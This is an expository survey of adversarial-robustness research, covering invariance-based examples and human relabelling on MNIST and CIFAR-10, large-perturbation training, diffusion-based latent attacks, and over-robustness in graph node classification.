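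The 2020 text reports that, of 100 L0 digits, 55 received a new label, 34 kept the original label and 18 had no agreed label, which adds up to 107. The workshop paper reports 48 with a new label, which brings the total to 100. So 48 is probably the correct count under the 70% rule, and 55 is probably the count based on the most common answer.

### How often classifiers agreed with the new label

The 2019 study tested an undefended network and five defended classifiers on the digits whose human label had changed. Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced two of the five, ABS and Binary-ABS, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), where they argued that MNIST was far from solved. ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis", learns what the digits of each class look like and picks the class that best explains the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding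 the pixels. Schott and colleagues found that most perturbations that fooled ABS moved the digit strongly towards the boundary that people perceive between two classes.

| Agreement with the new human label, 2019 study | L0 examples | L∞ examples, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 54% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 56%* | 0% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 27%* | 5%* |
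| Defence against sparse L0 changes | 38% | 0%* |

An asterisk means the examples fall outside the range of perturbations the defence was designed for. Whenever a classifier was wrong, it gave the original label.

These figures give only mixed support to the workshop paper's claim that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples. Three defended classifiers did worse than the undefended network on the L0 examples, but two did slightly better. On the L∞ examples the undefended network was already at zero, so no defended classifier could do worse.

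Tramèr and colleagues report much higher agreement for their undefended network, 80% on the L0 examples and 33% on the L∞ examples at ε = 0.3. All five defended classifiers in the 2019 table fall well below these figures. The 2020 case against the defences is therefore stronger, but it depends heavily on which undefended network is used for comparison. The L∞ figure also comes from only 21 digits, so 33% is just seven images.

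The clearest result comes from a certified classifier. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same answer at every point of the ball, so it holds even if no attack finds the worst point. At ε = 0.4, the classifier was certified to give the original label for 87% of test digits. On the automatic examples of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, its agreement with people fell to 12%.

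### Why a certificate can guarantee a mistake

A certified classifier gives the same answer throughout its certified ball, so if the ball crosses the true boundary, the classifier must be wrong somewhere in it. To prove this, a person only has to see a different class at some point in the ball, and no attack on the classifier is needed.

If the hand-made examples are typical of MNIST, at least 88% of digits have another class within an L∞ distance of 0.4. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore have an original-label accuracy O\*(0.4) of at most 12%. The certified classifier's 87% is far above this limit, so it must be wrong about many of the altered digits.

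*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports 76.3% accuracy on attacked MNIST digits at ε = 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a network that Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3. The improvement is large when scored with the original labels, but much of it may turn out to be excessive invariance once people relabel the digits. The 2.6% doesn't mean that the older network's predictions match human labels, because an attack can also make it misclassify digits that still look the same.

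Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to the distance measure. They call a distance aligned with the true-label function if it places every input closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. L0 distance is not aligned, since shifting a digit sideways by one pixel usually changes more pixels than turning an 8 into a 3.

They also prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance and one correctly labelled example of each class, a classifier could label any input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes. Replacing L∞ with a better norm may reduce the conflict, but removing it entirely would require solving the task.

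Their theory also explains why training can favour excessive invariance. Datasets contain overly robust features, which predict the class well but are harder to change than the class itself. For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (u, v). In the data, positive inputs are (1, 3) and negative inputs are (−1, −3), but the true class depends only on the sign of u.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 1.5 can change (1, 3) to (−0.5, 1.5), whose true label is negative. Under the original labels, a classifier that uses u gets 0% because it answers "negative", while one that uses v gets 100% because it answers "positive". Adversarial training with the original labels therefore selects the classifier that uses v, which is wrong about the attacked input.

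### Whether the attack size was simply too large

These results arguably count against the attack size used rather than against robustness training itself. In the example with u and v, an attack size of 0.9 leaves the true class unchanged, and both classifiers then score 100%. Likewise, a classifier need not keep its answer at ε = 0.4 if most digits can become another digit within that distance. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* describes the 2020 result as a problem of training at a "relatively large radius", and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) similarly links invariance-based attacks to models that are too robust at large sizes.

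The reply is right about the certified classifier, because proving that it errs requires another class inside the ball. Jacobsen and colleagues advise researchers to choose the radius carefully, but they found that some pairs of classes are much easier to turn into each other than others, so no single radius suits the whole dataset. A radius small enough for the closest pairs gives up robustness that the classifier could safely have on the rest.

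The reply explains less about training at smaller attack sizes. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against a range of attack sizes and found that those trained against larger attacks agreed with people less often. On examples of size 0.3 and above, even a network trained at ε = 0.2 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. An attack of size 0.2 can fade an old stroke only to 0.8 and raise a new one only to 0.2, so it is unlikely to change the class of many digits. The training had apparently made the network ignore changes larger than 0.2.

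The example with u and v suggests one possible reason. At an attack size of 0.9, both classifiers are perfect by the original labels, but the one that uses v leaves a much wider margin, so a training method that rewards wide margins may still produce that one. A smaller radius removes the contradiction between the two goals but doesn't ensure that the classifier learns the feature that people use.

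Restricting the attacker to perturbations that keep the true class, as label-preserving accuracy does, also avoids the contradiction. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* calls the images such an attacker can reach the oracle-invariant set, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes the restriction in its definition of an adversarial perturbation. Under that definition, an invariance-based example is not an adversarial perturbation of the original digit. The classifier's mistake still counts if an evaluator treats the altered digit as the original input, because the definition makes a perturbation of zero adversarial wherever the classifier is already wrong.

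### Training against both faults

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network can learn from invariance-based examples. They generated training examples with the 2020 algorithm, asked ten people to label 500 of them, and took the most common answer for each as the true class. They found that the algorithm's labels were often unreliable. They tested the network on the 100 hand-made digits from 2020.

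| Training | Unmodified digits | PGD at ε = 0.3, original labels | Hand-made examples, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then invariance-based with the algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then invariance-based with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
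| Adversarial, then invariance-based with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off on a new network. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 88.9%, but lowered agreement with people on the hand-made digits by 22 percentage points. The study trained with only one attack size, 0.3, so it can't separate the effect of robustness training in general from the effect of training at that size.

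Retraining on human labels worked much better than retraining on the algorithm's labels. With the algorithm's labels, the standard network's accuracy on unmodified digits fell to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Such low accuracy suggests that unstable retraining contributed to the drop, along with wrong labels. Even with human labels, training on one kind of example after the other made the network lose some of its earlier robustness.

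Training on both kinds together gave a better balance. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it gained 13 points on the hand-made digits and lost 10 under PGD. Which network is preferable depends on the attacks it will face. If ψ is the share of invariance-based examples among them, Rauter and colleagues score each network by

ψ · (accuracy on invariance-based examples) + (1 − ψ) · (accuracy under PGD).

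The jointly trained network scores highest when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. Below that range ordinary adversarial training is better, and above it standard training is better.

With only 100 test images for each kind of attack, differences of 10 to 13 points are about two standard errors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Rauter and colleagues also report 87% accuracy under PGD and 76% on the hand-made digits at an earlier point in the joint training. If they chose that point by looking at the test results, these figures are too high. They recommend repeating the experiment with more examples and other datasets and attack sizes.

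The trade-off also occurs in language models. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an example "fickle" if a small change wrongly alters the model's answer, and "obstinate" if the answer wrongly stays the same. For example, "sales rose in March" and "sales went up in March" are paraphrases. If an attacker changes "rose" to "fell" and the model still answers "paraphrase", the example is obstinate.

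Chen and colleagues found that standard adversarial training against fickle examples can make models more vulnerable to obstinate ones, in recognising paraphrases and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. They added contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent some pairs of inputs as similar and others as different. Training can then treat a change of wording differently from a change of meaning, even if both replace only one word. This method increases robustness to both fickle and obstinate examples.

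## Natural images under large pixel and latent changes

An attack can change what people see in a colour photograph with much smaller pixel changes than in a handwritten digit. The MNIST studies used L∞ sizes of 0.3 and 0.4, but on CIFAR-10 the standard size of 8/255 (about 0.03) already makes the original label wrong or doubtful for some images, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. Attacks on latent variables can alter a picture far more because they often set no limit on pixel changes.

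### People label attacked photographs

The most direct evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Without an attack, it classified 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it scored 73.71% with an attack size of 8/255, which was a record in 2024. It got the other 2,629 images wrong, including 632 that it had misclassified before any attack.

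Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images and then the clean versions. For each image, they had to pick one of the ten classes and rate their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked versions under similar instructions. The three people got an average of 64% of the attacked images right, and GPT-4 got 44%.

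With ten classes, someone who can't make out the object will still sometimes guess correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore counted an attacked image as valid only if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of the images the network got wrong and 7.3% of the whole test set.

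The study was small, and its labellers knew what it was about. They also saw each attacked image before its clean version, so memory may have affected their answers on the clean ones. Nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly.

### Ambiguous images and images that have changed class

Bartoldson and colleagues divide invalid images into deceptive ones, which clearly show an object of the wrong class, and ambiguous ones, which show no clear object. For each deceptive image, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. About 39% of the invalid images (roughly 284) were deceptive, and the other 443 or so were ambiguous.

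If people define the true label, a deceptive image is a label flip and the network's answer is correct. An ambiguous image has no agreed class, so the evaluator must decide whether to count it. We can calculate how much these decisions matter from the published counts if we assume that the 7,371 unlabelled images kept their original class.

| Scoring of the same network at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
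| Original label for every image | 73.7% |
| New label for deceptive images, ambiguous images count as errors | 76.6% |
| New label for deceptive images, ambiguous images left out | 80.1% |
| All invalid images left out | 79.5% |

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. However, those images became invalid under attacks on one network. AutoAttack would produce different perturbations against another network and make different images invalid, so a fixed list of exclusions would not suit every network.

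Removing an image also discards every milder perturbation of it, including any that would have fooled the network without changing the class. Label-preserving accuracy instead keeps the image and restricts the attacker to perturbations that preserve its class. The network fails on the 1,902 valid images, because people could still recognise the original class. It passes on the other 7,371 if AutoAttack missed no successful attacks, and it could pass or fail on the 727 invalid images. The counts therefore put label-preserving accuracy between 73.7% and 81.0%.

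### The ceiling on measured robustness

If people labelled all 7,371 remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues use this figure to estimate the upper limit on accuracy measured against the original labels. A network that always agreed with people would then score about 90%, because the original label is no longer right for the other 10% or so of images.

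The attack accounts for about six of the missing 9.5 points, which is close to the 7.3% of images that the validity rule rejects. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones, which puts their clean average between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. They would therefore have mislabelled about 300 to 400 of these images even without the attack.

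The real ceiling could also be lower than 90%. AutoAttack searched for images that mislead this network, and people then judged the results. If the network classified images as people do, the same attack would search for images that mislead people, and it might find more of them.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure by another route. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

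L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. As N and D grow without limit, the loss falls to E. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fit gives E = 0.48. They convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives a limit of 89.8%.

The striking agreement with the human figure is weak support. A more complex version of the formula gives E = 0.52, and the same straight line then puts the limit at 86.8%. No network in the study scored much above 75%, so both estimates extend the line far beyond the data. The study estimates that a network would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations of training to reach human performance, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

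Wrong labels explain only a small part of the shortfall in measured robustness. The 727 invalid images make up 28% of the network's errors, and people could still see the original class in most of the others. The 2024 record is about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues, who also score with AutoAttack, still described networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

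### Why a robust network brings out label flips

Whether 8/255 is too large depends partly on the network being attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people misread attacked images more often when the attack targeted an adversarially trained network. Images made against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, explains this with a simple model. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with high probability, such as 90%, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is α times the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate if α exceeds 3/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, this threshold is only 0.054.

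An attacker can reverse the average of the weak features by changing each of them by 2α, or about 0.11, without changing the strong feature or what a person would see. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature instead. To fool it, the attacker has to push that feature past zero, which takes a change of more than 1 and alters what a person would see. As networks become more robust, label flips should therefore make up a larger share of the attacks that still succeed.

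Addepalli and colleagues found, by looking at examples, that low-contrast images changed class at small attack sizes, while high-contrast images kept their class at large ones. This happens because lower contrast takes a smaller perturbation to erase. If an object and its background differ in brightness by c, an L∞ attacker can make them match by darkening one and lightening the other by c/2 per pixel. An attack of size 8/255 can therefore remove any edge with a contrast below 0.063, and one of size 16/255 can remove any edge with a contrast below 0.125. The strokes of an MNIST digit have a contrast of nearly 1, so they remain visible under much larger attacks.

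For the same reason, Addepalli and colleagues use a smaller limit for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, many with low contrast. They treat 4/255 as the largest imperceptible change for SVHN, compared with 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Their labels depend on both assumed limits, and the later human study found exceptions to the CIFAR-10 limit.

People usually notice that an image has been altered well before they stop recognizing its class. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to identify perturbed images. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but fairly often detected those at ε = 4.8 (apparently in units of 1/255). The study measured whether people noticed a change, so it gives no rate of label flips. It suggests that a perturbation need not be imperceptible for the old label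 to remain correct, since most labels are still correct at 8/255.

### Training at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues wanted networks to withstand attacks of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. At this size some attacked images look unchanged, while others begin to resemble another class. They set three goals:

- If people still see the original class, the network should give it.
- If people see a new class, the network should give the new one.
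- If people can't assign a class, the network may give any answer.

Ordinary adversarial training meets only the first of these goals, because it always uses the original label. When the attack makes a frog look partly like a deer, the network must still learn to classify it as a frog. Raising the training attack from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced one network's accuracy on clean images from 81.1% to 64.9%, but raised its accuracy under a gradient attack of 16/255 from 15.8% to 26.7%. With another standard method, TRADES, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images.

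The alternative in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* gradually increases the attack size during training:

1. Up to 12/255, the network learns to give the same output on the attacked image as on the clean one.
2. Above 12/255, every other training step uses an ordinary gradient attack, which may change the class. The target is then a mixture, α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ′), where f gives the network's class probabilities and δ′ is a perturbation at least as large as the largest training attack.
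3. The remaining steps use an attack that also tries to keep the image looking the same. It maximises the classification loss minus λ times the LPIPS distance, which compares two images by a network's internal responses to them. The target is the network's output on the clean image.

The network's own prediction on the strongly attacked image substitutes for a human label. This is reasonable only if the network already classifies images roughly as people do, which is more likely after the earlier rounds of robust training. The relabelling is also cautious, because α falls only from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives a clean image probabilities of 0.8 for "frog" and 0.1 for "deer", and the strongly attacked version 0.2 and 0.6. With α at 0.8, the target is 0.68 for "frog" and 0.20 for "deer", so the network learns to be less confident in "frog" but still to predict it.

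Addepalli and colleagues also trained versions without the mixed target and the LPIPS term, which brings the method close to ordinary adversarial training.

| Training of the same network on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Random search, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Without the mixed target and LPIPS | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
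| As above, attack size fixed at 16/255 | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |

The full method has the highest accuracy on clean images and at 8/255, but the lowest at 16/255. All of these scores use the original labels. If the attack at 16/255 changed the true class of some images, a network could score higher by ignoring the change, as the overly robust MNIST classifiers did. The two or three extra points in the lower rows could therefore be real robustness or excessive invariance, and we would need human labels to tell them apart.

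Addepalli and colleagues say that labelling attacked images during training is too expensive, so they reduce the problem by choosing attacks that are less likely to change the true label. Their main test at 16/255 uses random-search attacks, which don't follow the network's gradient and so seldom add features of another class. Against two of these attacks combined, a larger network trained with the full method scored 35.3%, compared with 30.9% for the best earlier method, with almost equal accuracy on clean images. The gain was greater on high-contrast images, whose true labels are the least likely to change. This makes it more credible that the method improves robustness, although that conclusion still relies on an assumption about what people would see in the attacked images.

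Redgrave and Czajka protect the label in a simpler way. A person or a trained network marks the pixels that matter for the class, and the training attack may change only the other pixels. The attack then can't erase the object, though it could still add part of another object beside it. They used training attacks of 8/255 and report higher accuracy on clean images, with robustness maintained or improved.

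### Distances between photographs of different classes

Other evidence supports keeping the original label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured L∞ distances between images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet. Apart from a few very noisy examples, the smallest distance was three to seven times the usual attack size. For MNIST, with an attack size of 0.1, it was 0.737 between two training images and 0.812 between a test image and a training image. If the usual attack size for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, the three-to-seven ratio implies a smallest distance between about 0.09 and 0.22.

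The study calls a dataset r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. On such a dataset, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If x is an image of a cat and z is any point within r of it, every image of another class is at least 2r from x and therefore at least r from z. A classifier that gives each point the class of its nearest labelled image will then label z as "cat" (ties aside). This rules out one explanation of poor robustness, that photographs of different classes lie too close together for any classifier to separate the regions around them.

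However, the argument assumes that z is still a cat. Nobody looked at the points between the photographs, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 photographs in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A measured distance between classes also gives only an upper bound on the distance to the true boundary, while the argument requires a lower bound. On the straight line from a photograph of a cat to one of a dog, the picture must stop being a cat somewhere, so the boundary is at most as far away as the dog and may be much closer.

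The midpoint between the two closest images from different classes is half their distance from each. It can't belong to both classes, so at least one of the original labels is wrong there. On MNIST this happens at an attack size of about 0.37, and the human labels showed that many digits change at even smaller sizes. On CIFAR-10, after an attack of size 8/255, the original labels no longer fit 727 images, although the nearest photograph of another class was usually at least three times that distance away.

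Later papers have sometimes overstated these measurements. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives r as three to seven times the usual attack size, but the original range is for the full distance between classes, which is 2r, so r is only about 1.5 to 3.5 times the attack size. The 2021 paper also treats separation as a property of real-world image datasets in general, although the measurements cover only four. Adding photographs to a dataset can reduce the smallest distance between its classes but never increase it.

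*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) compares the distances between classes with those within each class, and calls a sample misaligned if it is closer to an image of another class than to any other image of its own class. A dataset can contain many misaligned samples even when it is well separated, with no two images of different classes close together. Pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to what an image shows, even in well-separated datasets.

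### How a small latent step changes a picture

An image generator turns a list of latent variables z into a picture G(z). For a small step δ, the change in the picture is approximately

G(z + δ) − G(z) ≈ Jδ,

where J holds the pixel derivatives, as in the Squiggles attack. A step of length ε can change the picture by up to ε times the largest singular value of J, which is the most that J can stretch any step. If that value is 50, a latent step of 0.1 can produce a pixel change with an L2 length of 5.

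The size of a change, in either pixel space or latent space, doesn't determine whether an image's class has changed. Changing one latent variable might move a dog slightly to the left. Pixels along its outline could then go from black to white, the largest possible L∞ change, and the picture would still show a dog. Changing another latent variable might shorten the dog's muzzle and sharpen its ears until it looks like a cat, with a smaller change to each pixel.

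Latent steps affect content more than random pixel changes do because natural images vary in relatively few ways. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite an estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary along about 35 dimensions. Most directions in pixel space add noise, which people can often ignore. A good generator leaves those directions out, so nearly every latent step gives another natural-looking picture. That picture is less likely to be ambiguous, but it may clearly belong to another class.

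A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. An attacker can partly reverse this process for a given photograph, change the noisy version slightly, and let the model finish the picture. By the chain rule, the effect on the picture is the product of the effects of the remaining steps. If each of five steps stretched a change by a factor of 1.5, the total factor would be about 7.6. The model also tends to turn odd-looking changes into plausible details, such as a different texture or an extra object.

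### Attacks through generators

Song and co-workers introduced unrestricted adversarial examples in 2018. They dropped the limit on pixel distance and required only that the image look natural and show the intended class. They trained a network to generate images of each class, searched its latent variables for images that a classifier got wrong, and asked people to confirm that the results showed the intended class. This checks the label directly, but for generated images rather than perturbed photographs.

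Stutz and co-workers argued in 2019 that adversarial examples on the manifold of natural images are ordinary generalisation errors. Training on them should then also improve accuracy on new images, and they reported that it did. They labelled each example according to the class manifold it came from and did not check the label after the attack, so a picture from the "dog" manifold keeps the label "dog" even if people would call it a cat.

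Diffusion models have since made it possible to alter detailed photographs in this way. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, attacked eleven classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their attack can see the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each class, but not its gradients. It works as follows:

1. Convert the photograph into a noisy latent version by reversing the last five of the diffusion model's 20 steps.
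2. Try out small changes to the latent version, using up to 60 queries to the classifier, and keep a change that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class.
3. Let the diffusion model remove some noise, then repeat the search on the result.
4. After the last step, decode the latent version into a picture.

The latent bound applies to each search separately. With one search before the first step and one at each of the five steps, a bound of 0.1 allows six changes of up to 0.1 each, so the total change can be several times the bound. The bound is therefore not an attack size in the usual sense. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that makes only one change, at the beginning.

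| Latent bound | Accuracy with a change at every step | Accuracy with a single change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 78.9% (two classifiers) | – |
| 0.07 | 36.1% (ResNet-50) | – |
| 0.1 | 22.4% (two classifiers) | 34.5% (ResNet-50) |
| 0.15 | – | 20.9% (ResNet-50) |

The figures for the two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, are averages. When a change was made at every step, raising the bound above 0.1 did not lower accuracy further. These accuracies are measured against the original labels, so an error may mean either that the attack fooled the classifier about an object people still recognise or that it changed the object.

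Chen and colleagues support their claim that the attack preserves image content with measures of image quality and example images. Their main measure, FID, compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set, and lower values mean a closer match. FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9 as the latent bound increased from 0.02 to 0.1. This suggests that the attacked images still look natural, but FID can't detect label flips. If an attack turned every cat into a perfect dog and every dog into a perfect cat, FID would hardly change. In the published examples, the attack mostly altered fine textures and left the objects recognisable. These examples are better evidence that the content is preserved, but they cover only a few images.

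The label is most doubtful for the strongest version of the attack, which adds guidance that steers the diffusion model towards the classifier's second choice. If the classifier ranks "dog" first and "wolf" second for a photograph, the guidance moves the image towards "wolf". With 120 queries per step, adding this guidance reduced average accuracy on the eleven classifiers from 12.1% to 6.1%, while FID rose from 59.6 to 67.4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance can introduce features of the competing class. If the image does come to show a wolf, "wolf" is the correct label, but the score counts it as an error.

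They therefore offer a milder version, which searches for a small change to the text description that guides the model. With 60 queries per step for the image and about as many for the description, it reduced average accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised FID by only 0.7. Guidance towards the second choice also has little effect without the latent changes. It left accuracy at 85.2% for ResNet-50 and 88.8% for ViT-B, so it can't have turned many photographs into clear examples of another class.

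Even with human labels, accuracy under this attack might not fall and then rise as the latent bound grows. Each search stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, and in the linear example, stopping there removed the rise completely. The linear result may not apply exactly here, because the later denoising steps may still move the image further. An attack that kept pushing towards the second choice would be more likely to produce clear label flips, and recomputed-label accuracy could then recover at larger latent bounds.

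## Graphs and other problems with a computable answer

People can relabel an altered photograph by looking at it, but they can't do this with a network of a thousand linked items. For some problems of this kind, a formula or a proof gives the correct answer after the change. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) used such a formula to check common attacks on graphs and found that many of them change the true class.

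### Classifying the nodes of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Node classification means predicting a node's class from its own features and its neighbours. In a citation network, the class might be the paper's subject and the features might be its words. The usual attack adds or removes edges at one target node, so the attack size ε is the number of edges changed.

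Changing a few edges can change a node's true class, although researchers usually assume it doesn't. The average paper in Cora, a widely used citation network, has only about four edges, so a few changes can replace most of its neighbourhood. Some attacks keep the distribution of edges per node close to the original so that the change is harder to notice, but this doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same. Suppose one edge joins biology papers A and B, and another joins physics papers C and D. If an attacker replaces them with A–D and C–B, every paper has as many edges as before, but both edges now join a biology paper to a physics paper.

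To find out when the class changes, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs with the contextual stochastic block model. It adds nodes one at a time:

1. A fair coin decides which of two classes the new node belongs to.
2. The node's 21 features come from a normal distribution centred on the mean of its class. The two means are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative.
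3. The node gets an edge to each existing node with a probability of 0.63% if the two share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

With 1,000 nodes, a node has on average 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, much as in Cora.

Because these probabilities are known, anyone can calculate which class is more likely for a node in any graph, attacked or not. The classifier that always picks the more likely class is called Bayes-optimal, and no other classifier has a lower expected error rate. Gosch and colleagues use this classifier as the true-label function.

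The calculation is short when the classes are equally common. Let t be how far the node's features lie from the midpoint between the two means, in standard deviations towards the mean of its original class. Let s be the number of neighbours in that class and d the number in the other. The log odds in favour of the original class are then approximately

K · t + 1.44 · (s − d).

Almost all of the 1.44 is the natural logarithm of 0.63/0.15. For example, a node with K = 1, t = 0.5, three neighbours of its own class and one of the other has log odds of 0.5 + 2.88 = 3.38. Each new edge to the other class lowers them by 1.44, to 0.50 after two edges and −0.94 after three, so the third edge flips the label. Removing an edge to the node's own class has the same effect, and Gosch and colleagues prove that no edge change lowers the log odds more. The number of changes needed to flip the label therefore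 exactly measures sample ease.

This oracle's labels are less certain than those from the crossing check in the Squiggles task, because the features and edges don't fully determine the class. At K = 1, the oracle recovers the class assigned by the coin flip for 91.7% of nodes.

Another objection is that changing edges may not change the class. If an attacker adds three links from physics papers to a biology paper, the paper is still about biology, so the original label is still right and the new links are false evidence. The recomputed label is right if edges help define the class, as they might when sorting people into social circles, or if the evaluator wants to know which class the graph now supports. Gosch and colleagues ask which class the graph now supports, so their results measure whether a model follows the evidence in the graph. This is a reasonable test, but in some applications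 a defender wants to prevent the model from following planted evidence.

### How often common attacks change the class

Gosch and colleagues connected each test node to a fixed number of nodes from the other class and counted how often this changed the test node's Bayes-optimal class.

| Share of nodes whose class changed | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
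| 2 new edges | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 new edges | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 new edges | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node already had | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it already had | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 5, the features alone identify the class of 99.3% of nodes, so the edges hardly matter and attacks flip few labels. Where edges do matter, even small attacks flip many labels. At K = 1, a model that classifies every node correctly and never changes its answer when three edges are added would have perfect accuracy on the original labels but be wrong about 47% of the attacked nodes.

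### Robustness beyond the change of class

Gosch and colleagues call this fault over-robustness. A model is over-robust at a node if it classifies the node correctly before the attack and still predicts the same class after a change to the graph that alters the node's true class. The attacked graph then corresponds to an invariance-based adversarial example in images.

To measure the fault, they count how many edge changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of edges, and average over all nodes. They then repeat the calculation, but stop each count just before the true class changes. Over-robustness is the fraction by which the second average is lower than the first. In the example above, the node has four edges and its class changes at the third new edge. If the attacker may add four edges and the model never changes its prediction, the first count is four and the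 second is two, so over-robustness at this node is one half.

The next table gives this share when the attacker may change as many edges as the target node has. The weak attack connects the target to nodes of the other class whose features most resemble its own. Nettack, an established attack, picks the edges that most worsen the predictions of a simple substitute for the model.

| Over-robustness | Weak attack, K = 0.5 | Weak attack, K = 2 | Nettack, K = 0.5 | Nettack, K = 2 | Accuracy without attack, K = 0.5 |
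|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron that ignores edges | 35.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 19.2% | 57.2% |
| Graph convolutional network | 30.3% | 14.1% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 71.5% |
| Graph attention network | 29.2% | 15.7% | 15.1% | 5.4% | 77.6% |
| Label propagation | 13.7% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional network with label propagation | 20.9% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 86.1% |

The perceptron ignores edges, so under an attack that doesn't depend on the model it shows the maximum measurable over-robustness. The graph networks come close to this maximum under the weak attack, probably because they combine the features of neighbouring nodes but do not use the neighbours' known labels. A neighbour from the other class with similar features hardly changes the combined features, but the Bayes-optimal classifier counts the edge in full because it uses the neighbour's label.

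Label propagation does use those labels. Each node repeatedly averages its neighbours' class scores, while the nodes with known labels keep feeding those labels back in. When it runs on top of a graph network, the network's predictions fill in for nodes without labels. Adding label propagation reduced the convolutional network's over-robustness at K = 0.5 from 30.3% to 20.9% under the weak attack. It also raised accuracy, as expected when a model receives more information. Gosch and colleagues say the addition does not lower accuracy, but their detailed figures show a loss of about one percentage point for the convolutional network at K = 3 and above, where features matter more than edges.

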